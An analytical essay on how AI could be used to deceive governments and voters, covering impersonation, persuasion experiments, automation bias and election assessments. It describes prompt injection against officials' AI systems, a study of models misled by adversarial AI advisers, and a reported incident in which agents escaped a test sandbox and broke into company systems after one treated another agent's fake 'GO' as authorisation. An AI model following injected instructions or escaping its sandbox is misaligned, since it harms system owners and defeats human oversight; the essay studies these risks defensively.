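The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes impersonations going back to at least 2023. The impostors start with a subject the target knows well, then move the conversation to an encrypted app. Some ask about trade and security negotiations, which would interest a foreign state. Others want money, a passport copy or an authentication code, and may be ordinary criminals.

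Russia makes similar complaints about the West. Lenta.ru's *В МИД предупредили Запад о последствиях создания дипфейков с Лавровым и Захаровой* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a Russian foreign ministry official warned of serious consequences from Western-made deepfakes of Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov and the ministry's spokeswoman. Whether or not the accusation is true, it will make it easier for Russia to dismiss a genuine recording as fake later.

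The best evidence that a fake voice can produce a decision the deceiver chose in advance comes from fraud, where there is little doubt that the deception produced the decision, unlike in most of the military cases. Criminals using a cloned lawyer's voice and a fake WhatsApp identity reportedly got the Italian bank Fideuram to transfer $108 million (*Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice*, International Business Times UK, 2026). *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a Zoom call in which a fake prime minister of Singapore helped scammers take $3.8 million from a victim.

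A bank transfer, however, needs the consent of only a few people and can be completed within hours. No published impersonation of an official is known to have changed a government's decision. Governments have good reasons to keep quiet about successful ones, so the known cases may over-represent failures.

### A long relationship with an artificial persona

In *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI*, Kremidas-Courtney (2026) argues that chatbots can do the work of a case officer, the intelligence officer who recruits and handles agents. A case officer gains someone's trust by listening, agreeing and asking for slightly more each time. Chatbots copy a user's way of speaking, adapt to each reply and tend to agree. They can do this with millions of people at once, while a case officer works on one relationship at a time.

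This argument remains unproven. Kremidas-Courtney supports it with experiments on political opinions and charitable donations, which didn't test whether anyone would betray an employer or change official advice. In the MEK's impersonation of an activist and the attempted recruitment in Syria, operators tried parts of the method, but not on officials who shape a government's decisions. There is no publicly documented case of an artificial persona steering such an official over months.

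In the nearest case, the targets were people around government. From April 2025, a group that industry investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service posed as a fictitious State Department official and approached scholars, journalists and former diplomats. Citizen Lab described what was probably the same campaign. One victim was Keir Giles, a co-author of the Canadian study of reflexive control, who gave the attackers access to his email after a patient exchange of messages. Even an expert on the theory can accept a plausible bureaucratic request. But the attackers wanted access to his account rather than influence over a decision, and they may have written the messages without AI.

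AI makes conversation cheaper, but this matters less for the most important targets, because an intelligence service can already afford to assign a human officer to a foreign minister. AI would help more with the hundreds of aides, researchers and retired officials who each have too little influence to justify an officer's time.

### Distorting what an AI system reads

Governments already rely on AI for decisions about force. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps to identify targets. Before 2026, a 20-person unit using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. A smaller staff also means fewer people to notice that a target looks wrong. US forces reportedly used Maven extensively in the war against Iran. Civilian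 leaders use ordinary chatbots too. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked them for a second opinion.

A sender could mislead an official's AI system with physical decoys or with false reports in the public sources it reads. If 20 websites copy one report, the system may present them as 20 separate confirmations. A sender could also hide instructions in a document, such as an order to leave out a certain fact, because language models don't reliably distinguish the text they are analysing from commands they should follow. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

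The sender may also be able to test a message in advance. This is easier with an AI model than with a foreign minister, because anyone can download an open model or buy access to a commercial one. If the sender knows which model a ministry uses, it can try hundreds of versions of a report on a copy and send the one that works. It would still have to guess the ministry's instructions to the model and what else the model will read, and classified systems take much of their material from sources an outsider can't easily reach. No public case shows a state changing another state's decision by any of these methods, so concern about this danger also rests on argument, supported by experiments on the separate steps.

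### Do people defer to AI advice?

Distorted AI advice affects a decision only if someone follows it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* names automation bias as the main danger when people and machines work together on national security. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it.

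In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Knowing a little about AI may therefore make people trust its advice more than knowing nothing about it.

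But participants had identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so changing their answers does not necessarily show bias.

The same problem affects the comparison with future officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the paper's summary tables, cadets changed their answers in 14% of cases and civilians in 23%, while the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, which is nearly the same ratio. The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI help, though they say they can't prove it. Cadets had also got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they needed advice less.

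Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible as long as the tests resemble the conditions of use. A system that passed every test with honest data can still give bad advice when an enemy controls some of the data.

Other evidence suggests that people can trust AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave too little weight to AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own information. But they also made less effort when the AI was confident. This loss of effort may help a deceiver more than blind trust would, because an analyst who stops looking won't find reports that contradict a forgery.

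Trusting computers too much and trusting them too little have both killed people. In 2003, failures in the automated identification system of US Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the airliner correctly, but the crew rejected that information. Telling officers to distrust computers would therefore be a poor defence.

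### Do models resist misleading advice?

An AI system that advises an official may take advice from other AI systems. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks. The models had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, pick the best offer from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent them suggestions after being instructed either to help or to mislead them.

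Misleading advice reduced the models' average success rate from about 71% to 31%. Results varied widely. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell by 75 percentage points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks, though these figures are rough because there were so few tasks.

The models could recognise bad advice when asked to rate it, but they didn't act on that judgement when nobody asked for it. On a scale from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal), they rated misleading suggestions −0.47 on average and helpful ones 0.54.

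Robinson and colleagues therefore tried two remedies. One was a sentence warning the model that the advice might be manipulative. The other used three separate queries. One extracts the action the adviser recommends, another rates that action with the adviser's arguments withheld, and another picks an action with the advice withheld entirely. If the recommended action differs from the one picked without advice, the program follows the adviser only when the level of trust assigned to the adviser, λ, exceeds the model's estimated success rate without help, τ.

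| | Success with misleading advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Separate queries | 67% | 74% |

With separate queries, the models did about as well as they had without any advice, whether the adviser was honest or not. The reason lies in the formula. Trust starts at 0.5, and with the researchers' settings a first rating of v changes it to

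λ = 0.5 + 0.25 × v × |v|.

A helpful suggestion with a typical rating of 0.54 raises λ only to 0.57. If τ is 0.7, the program ignores the suggestion, and it accepts a first suggestion only if the rating is at least about 0.9. The procedure protects the model largely by making it disregard advice, which is a serious drawback in an intelligence system meant to use other people's reports.

OpenAI models showed a similar weakness outside this experiment in July 2026, when they escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Robinson and colleagues quote one agent's written reasoning, which at first ruled out damage to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board with an invented six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and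 ran the code. Cutting the time for a decision is one of Ionov's four methods, and it apparently worked on an AI agent in this case.

Some models may be much harder to influence than others. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports several pairings in which attempts at persuasion had no measured effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Mini. Gemini 3.1 had a strong positive effect on Gemma 4-31B in two experiments and a negative effect in a third. A sender therefore can't assume that a message that works on one model, or in one setting, will work elsewhere.

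### One adviser and thousands of voters

Changing 5,000 votes in an election with 10 million voters affects 0.05% of the vote, which matters only in an extremely close race. A national security adviser who believes a false report, however, can pass it to a head of government the same evening. Some decisions, such as whether to shoot down an aircraft, also leave no time to correct the error.

A single source can mislead senior officials. An Iraqi informant known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and American analysts relied on the German reports without properly questioning him themselves. Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claim in his speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein. His story reached the people who decided on the war, but the US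 government had other reasons to invade and would probably have done so without him.

Governments have defences that a voter lacks. Staff check papers before a minister sees them, and officials from other departments look for mistakes in proposals they dislike. Rival intelligence agencies have their own sources and gain prestige by exposing one another's errors. A sender has to mislead enough of these people or find a leader who ignores them. Curveball's story succeeded partly because it fit what many of them already believed.

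Sharing an AI system could weaken the protection agencies get from checking information independently. In a hypothetical case, three agencies each miss a certain forgery 30% of the time. If they check it independently, all three miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all rely on the same AI summary, and the forgery makes that summary wrong 30% of the time, they could all miss it 30% of the time. Using different products may not help much if they run on the same underlying model.

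### Protections

The simplest protection against an impostor is to confirm the request through a second channel. The FBI advises people to find a phone number independently and call it, or to use an account they have already verified, and suggests that families agree on a secret word. These checks work however good the imitation is. In 2025 someone who impersonated Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, seemed to have obtained the contacts from her phone, but the calls and messages did not come from her number, so calling that number would have exposed the fraud.

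Looking for flaws in the image is less reliable than checking through a second channel. The FBI lists distorted hands and unnatural movements as signs, but concedes that AI-made content is often difficult to identify. Cardin became suspicious because of the caller's questions. Using a second channel takes time, and an impostor will usually claim there isn't any, so the rule also has to cover urgent requests from superiors.

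To guard against distorted inputs, an agency needs sources with independent origins. A summary should trace each claim to where it first appeared, so that 20 copies count as one report. An analyst can also write down a judgement before seeing the AI's, much as Robinson and colleagues kept one query away from the advice. This makes disagreements easier to notice and makes the drop in effort that Agarwal and colleagues measured less likely. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita likewise recommend changes in training, design and organisational processes in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), rather than relying on the alertness of the person in charge.

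An agency should keep a record of the documents and instructions its AI system received, the version of the model and the answer it gave. If a report later proves false, investigators can run the system again without it. They would need many runs, because a model's answers vary, but a consistent change in the recommendation would show that the report had influenced it. Historians can't run this test on a general who received a forged message. An enemy could use the record to rehearse its next deception, so the agency has to guard it as closely as the intelligence itself.

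## From experimental effects to strategic effects

Chatbots change people's opinions in experiments, yet most past influence operations had no measurable effect on the public. Those operations are reasonable evidence of how hard it is to reach an audience, but they reveal little about how a persuasive conversation affects someone who takes part in it.

A rough estimate of an operation's effect multiplies five numbers:

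people who change their choice = people in the audience × share reached × share of those who converse × share of those whose choice changes × share of that change that lasts

The fourth number is a net figure, so it subtracts the people who move away from the sender's side.

### Two cases with assumed figures

Suppose a country has 10 million voters. In the first case, a foreign state runs a covert network of AI personas on social media. In the second, it slants the answers of a popular AI assistant. All the shares in the table are assumptions.

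| | Persona network | Slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share reached | 2% | 30% |
| Share of those who converse | 10% | 100% |
| Share whose choice changes | 5% | 1% |
| People who change their choice | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Still changed a month later, if 40% of the effect lasts | 400 | 12,000 |

The assistant talks to 3 million people and the personas talk to 20,000, so the assistant changes 30 times as many choices, although each of its users is only a fifth as likely to change. If everyone who changes moves from one candidate to the other, the personas shift the gap between the candidates by 0.02 percentage points and the assistant shifts it by 0.6 points.

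Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the most important factor is the one a state can change most. Better persuasion offers limited gains, since AI's effect was about 1.6 times that of elite debaters in the experiments comparing them. The number of people in conversation, by contrast, differs by a factor of 150 between the two cases.

The assumption that one in ten people will converse with a persona is probably too high. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, advertised a political chatbot on Meta and offered people $1 to talk with it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate the persona network would change about 90 choices instead of 1,000. A persona that joins an existing argument might get more people to converse than an advertisement does, but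 nobody has published that rate.

The assistant's 30% is also generous, because most people don't discuss elections with a chatbot. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from October 2026 in which about half of American adults used chatbots but only 8% used them for information on the midterms. With 8% in place of 30%, the assistant changes 8,000 choices. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) adds that 40% of that group, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. These figures also cover all chatbots combined, and a foreign state is unlikely to control even one of them.

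A slanted assistant could bring up politics in other conversations. But in the eight-week experiment with covert persuasion, 40% of users never saw the chatbot mention the subject it was meant to persuade them about, and the average effect was close to zero.

AI summaries in search results reach more people than chatbots do, because people see them without having to open a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults come across them at least sometimes. The company that writes the summaries therefore has the largest audience, while a foreign state can only try to plant claims in them.

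The last factor depends mostly on timing. In the experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month and 15% after five to ten months, so an operator would do best to hold its conversations in the final week. An assistant that people use every day could renew its effect, but the covert experiment gives little reason to expect this to add much.

### Opposing persuasion

In a real election, other people are trying to persuade the same voters. If a rival assistant with 20% of the voters changes 1% of its users' choices in the other direction, the net effect of the first assistant falls from 30,000 to 10,000. Opposing efforts may not cancel out, though. If nobody has noticed a persona network, nobody will respond to it directly, and ordinary campaigns will reach its targets only by chance.

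An operation that is discovered can easily lose more votes than it won. Suppose a tenth of 10 million voters hear that a foreign state's fake accounts support a candidate, and one in a thousand of those turns against the candidate. The candidate loses 1,000 votes, as many as the persona network won before its effect began to fade. In one experiment, a short warning about what chatbots can do halved their effect, so a publicity campaign could weaken the operation without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates.

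### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison of chatbots with ordinary campaigning. In their first experiment, with 5,198 Americans, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and a month later the effect had fallen to about 5 points. A second experiment, with a newer model, three issues and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, again found no advantage for the chatbot.

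These chatbots may have been less persuasive than those a state could now build. Their instructions were to listen, show vulnerability and build rapport, and in the later British experiments this approach worked less well than presenting facts.

Chen and colleagues then estimated the cost of changing one voter's position. They tried three ways of finding people to talk with the chatbot, and assumed that each conversation would have the full 5-point lasting effect.

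| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. In the unpaid Meta campaign, about 99% of the cost was spent finding people for the model to talk to, so cheaper models would hardly change the total.

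For ordinary advertising, the paper gives $100 per persuaded voter. This figure depends on two pessimistic assumptions. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain when people saw it on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest answer, 1%. It also uses a price of $50 per thousand views, which political practitioners had suggested, although Google's own figures ran from $2.70 to $8.10. Other combinations give very different results:

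| Price per thousand views | Effect that remains outside the survey | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1% | $100 |
| $50 | 14% | $7 |
| $8.10 | 1% | $16 |
| $8.10 | 14% | $1.16 |

The paper's main comparison is therefore fragile. It reduces the effect of advertisements by 99% but leaves the effect of chatbots unchanged, and chatbots cost more in every row except the first. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14%, each persuaded voter would cost about $340 to $530.

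Scale is a separate limit. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They estimate that a month of YouTube advertising would produce 21,000 votes, again with the 1% assumption, or 294,000 with 14%.

A covert persona network can approach people directly instead of buying advertisements, which made up almost the whole cost of a conversation in the Meta campaign. It would have to keep replacing deleted accounts, but the potential saving is the best economic argument for taking such networks seriously.

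### Limited demand and scarce attention

In 2023, the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that growing fears about AI and elections were overblown. They pointed out that most people see little false content, and that the minority who seek it out already have more than they can read. Cheaper production increases the supply without increasing demand. Better quality also adds little, because crude fabrications already satisfy people who want to believe them, and most other people rely on mainstream news.

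In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that AI did not have the large effects predicted and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. Their shorter version for the Reuters Institute, *Generative AI and elections*, gives the difficulty of mass persuasion as one reason.

Limited demand and scarce attention both reduce the share of people reached. There is good evidence for this: Doppelganger's fake newspaper sites drew few readers, and some AI-written posts got only a handful of views. Trusted sources instead reduce the share of people reached whose choice changes, because a voter who hears the opposite from a familiar newscaster has a reason to dismiss what the persona says.

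The argument about demand doesn't apply to AI assistants, however. People who use an assistant for recipes or homework can receive a slanted answer without wanting false content. The 2023 article also predates most research on persuasive conversations with AI and deals mainly with posts, images and articles.

The experiments may still exaggerate the share of people who would change their choice. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) reexamined transcripts from the 2024 study in which GPT-4 Turbo argued with believers in conspiracy theories. The people most invested in a theory often resisted. Some dismissed the chatbot as gullible, and one told it that it believed anything written down. Wardle and colleagues argue that a survey before and after one conversation misses how people's ideas about a chatbot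 affect what they accept from it. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether the averages are too high or too low, because someone who thinks a chatbot has read everything may defer to it too much.

### Persistent agents and false consensus

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) make the opposing case in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared aims while varying their tone, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and work across platforms. They acknowledge that the Internet Research Agency's Twitter posts had no detectable effect on opinions. However, they attribute this partly to the limits of human staff, who cost money and can test only a few ideas, and argue that swarms would remove those limits.

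Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to raise several of the factors. Agents could map social networks, find receptive communities and join them, which would increase the share of people reached. Realistic slang, photographs and posting habits would help the personas avoid detection and make people more willing to talk to them. Agents that stay in a community for months could renew an effect before it fades.

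Their most important argument is that when many seemingly independent accounts agree, people who never converse with them may conclude that most others hold that view and adjust their own. The product above omits these onlookers. Suppose ten people read each of the persona network's 20,000 conversations, and one in a thousand changes their choice. That adds 200 people to the original 1,000. If the apparent consensus changed one reader in a hundred, it would add 2,000, more than the conversations themselves. No experiment in a real election has measured what share of readers change their choice this way.

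Swarms would have more trouble learning from people's responses than Schroeder and colleagues suggest. They imagine agents running millions of small tests and copying the winning messages. To tell whether a new message changes 6% of choices instead of 5%, an operator needs about 8,100 conversations with each version (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level). The persona network has 20,000 conversations, enough to make this comparison only once. It would also have to know how each person voted. Likes and replies are easier to count, so a swarm would probably learn to attract attention long before it learned to change votes.

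Schroeder and colleagues doubt that honest swarms could simply counter malicious ones, because social media reward outrage and honest operators can't impersonate people. This is a good argument about reach but a weaker one about persuasion, since false claims did not make models more persuasive in the British experiments. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional, and mention that growing scepticism and a return to accountable news outlets could limit these harms.

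DiResta, who regards the effect on public opinion as unsettled, agrees that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns.

### The first autonomous networks

The forecasts have begun to come true on the technical side. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of agents built on open Chinese models. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, wrote the posts and coordinated them with little human help. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent this. The article relies on security researchers and unnamed US officials, and it describes the campaigns as crude. It shows that agents can now carry out every stage of an influence campaign, but doesn't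 establish that anyone changed their mind.

*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, makes a much stronger claim. It describes a seven-day campaign against a heart medicine in which five AI personas entered a Reddit forum for anxious patients. The campaign supposedly reached more than 85,000 people, got 347 real users to repeat its claims and raised searches for natural heart supplements by 35%. The report introduces the campaign as an illustration and later calls it a demonstrated capability, but does not say whether it ran on real platforms or in a simulation. If it was real, it exposed sick people to false medical advice. Without that information, the figures are not evidence of what such a system can do. Even if the figures are accurate, only 0.4% of the people reached repeated the claims.

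The report's tests of eight models are more informative. The share of prompts that produced rule-breaking misinformation ranged from 5.75% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 80% for an open model without its safety training. An operator can therefore easily find a model that will produce misinformation, but the tests did not measure whether the text persuaded anyone.

### What assessments of elections could detect

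Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* describes two incidents from 2024, an AI imitation of President Biden's voice that discouraged up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters from voting and a fake image of Taylor Swift endorsing Trump. It also cites the Alan Turing Institute, which found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. The institute's researchers looked for known cases of AI-generated content and compared election results with polls. That method could detect a collapse in a candidate's support, but polls are often wrong by two or three points, so it would have missed a shift as small as the slanted assistant's 0.6 points.

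Other researchers have tried to find out how much AI-generated content political campaigns use. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes an archive that New York University's Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics built with the help of an association of political consultants. It covers minor races as well as famous deepfakes. Such an archive can help correct exaggerated claims about how common AI content is, but it can't be used to measure how voters responded to that content.

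By the November 2026 US midterms, AI was an ordinary campaign tool. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and that Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the advertisements. Republicans then lost badly, and James Talarico, the target of the false video linked to Russia and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas.

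Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, treats this as a failure of the advertisements, and Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning to use them. The result rules out the idea that heavy use of AI wins elections by itself, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and Republicans might have lost more without the advertisements. Only a comparison between randomly chosen areas with and without the advertisements could settle that. For the same reason, Talarico's victory doesn't show that the false video didn't hurt him.

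CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reaches a similar view of the result, but quotes experts who think the real harm may be deeper divisions and lost trust. This is possible, but election results can't test it, and surveys would have to separate the effect of AI from many other causes of distrust. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, which drew on monitoring of online platforms, found that the results raised tensions within political communities but did not lead to disruptive activity. Such monitoring can detect calls for protest or violence, but it would miss voters who changed sides without posting about it.

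Researchers also studied what voters asked chatbots. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises a conference held just before the vote, where Jonathan Nagler reported that 5% to 18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political. Most asked for facts rather than judgements. In another study, answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate 92% to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish. These findings suggest that a slanted assistant would have fewer opportunities to persuade than its number of users implies. They also point to a different danger, since a wrong polling date could stop someone from voting without changing their opinion.

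Every assessment of foreign campaigns also depends on someone finding them. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) uses X's removal of a Chinese bot network to argue that the United States has dismantled much of its system for detecting such operations. DiResta has a personal stake in the argument, having helped run one of the research projects that critics accused of censorship. But the point holds for the midterms, because fewer investigators would have found fewer operations even if the true number had risen.

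### From public opinion to a state's decision

An operation that changes votes still has to change the winner, and the winner has to do what the sender wants. Suppose the slanted assistant shifts the margin by 0.6 points, and the sender's candidate would otherwise lose by less than that in one election out of 30. Suppose also that a win raises the chance of the decision the sender wants by 40 percentage points. The operation would then bring about that decision in roughly 1.3% of elections (1/30 × 0.4). The one-in-30 and 40-point figures are assumptions, but the chance is low even with favourable ones.

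Governments often disappoint those who wanted them elected. Russia's 2016 operation supported Donald Trump. The following summer, the US Congress passed new sanctions on Russia by 98 votes to 2 in the Senate and 419 to 3 in the House. Trump objected to the law but signed it.

A referendum connects the public to a decision more directly, but governments can avoid carrying out the result. In April 2016, 61% of Dutch voters rejected the European Union's association agreement with Ukraine, which Russia opposed. The vote was advisory and turnout was 32%. The Dutch government obtained a declaration that the agreement promised Ukraine neither EU membership nor military aid, then ratified the agreement in 2017.

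A sender may be able to influence officials without persuading many voters, by changing what officials think the public cares about. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University studied 11 false stories that Storm-1516, the Russian group behind the Talarico video, spread about President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's supposed luxury purchases. They counted posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy together with a telltale word such as "yacht" or "Cartier", as they explain in the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). There were almost no such posts before each story appeared. In the week afterwards, such posts made up on average 8% of all posts about him.

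This is a large share, although the researchers chose well-documented stories, which were probably among the more successful. A count of words also includes those of people who mocked or debunked a story. Linvill argues that such a campaign can influence policymakers who mistake the conversation for public opinion. In Lefebvre's terms, it changes policymakers' picture of what voters think, which is one basis for their decisions. A swarm that faked a consensus could do the same.

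Officials can check that picture against opinion polls, which are harder to fake than posts, but polls may become easier to fake. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that passed almost all the checks online surveys use to exclude bots.

The members of Congress who repeated the yacht story were debating aid to Ukraine at the time. Congress delayed the aid for months, but a dispute over security at the Mexican border was a major cause of the delay. In April 2024, Congress approved about $61 billion.
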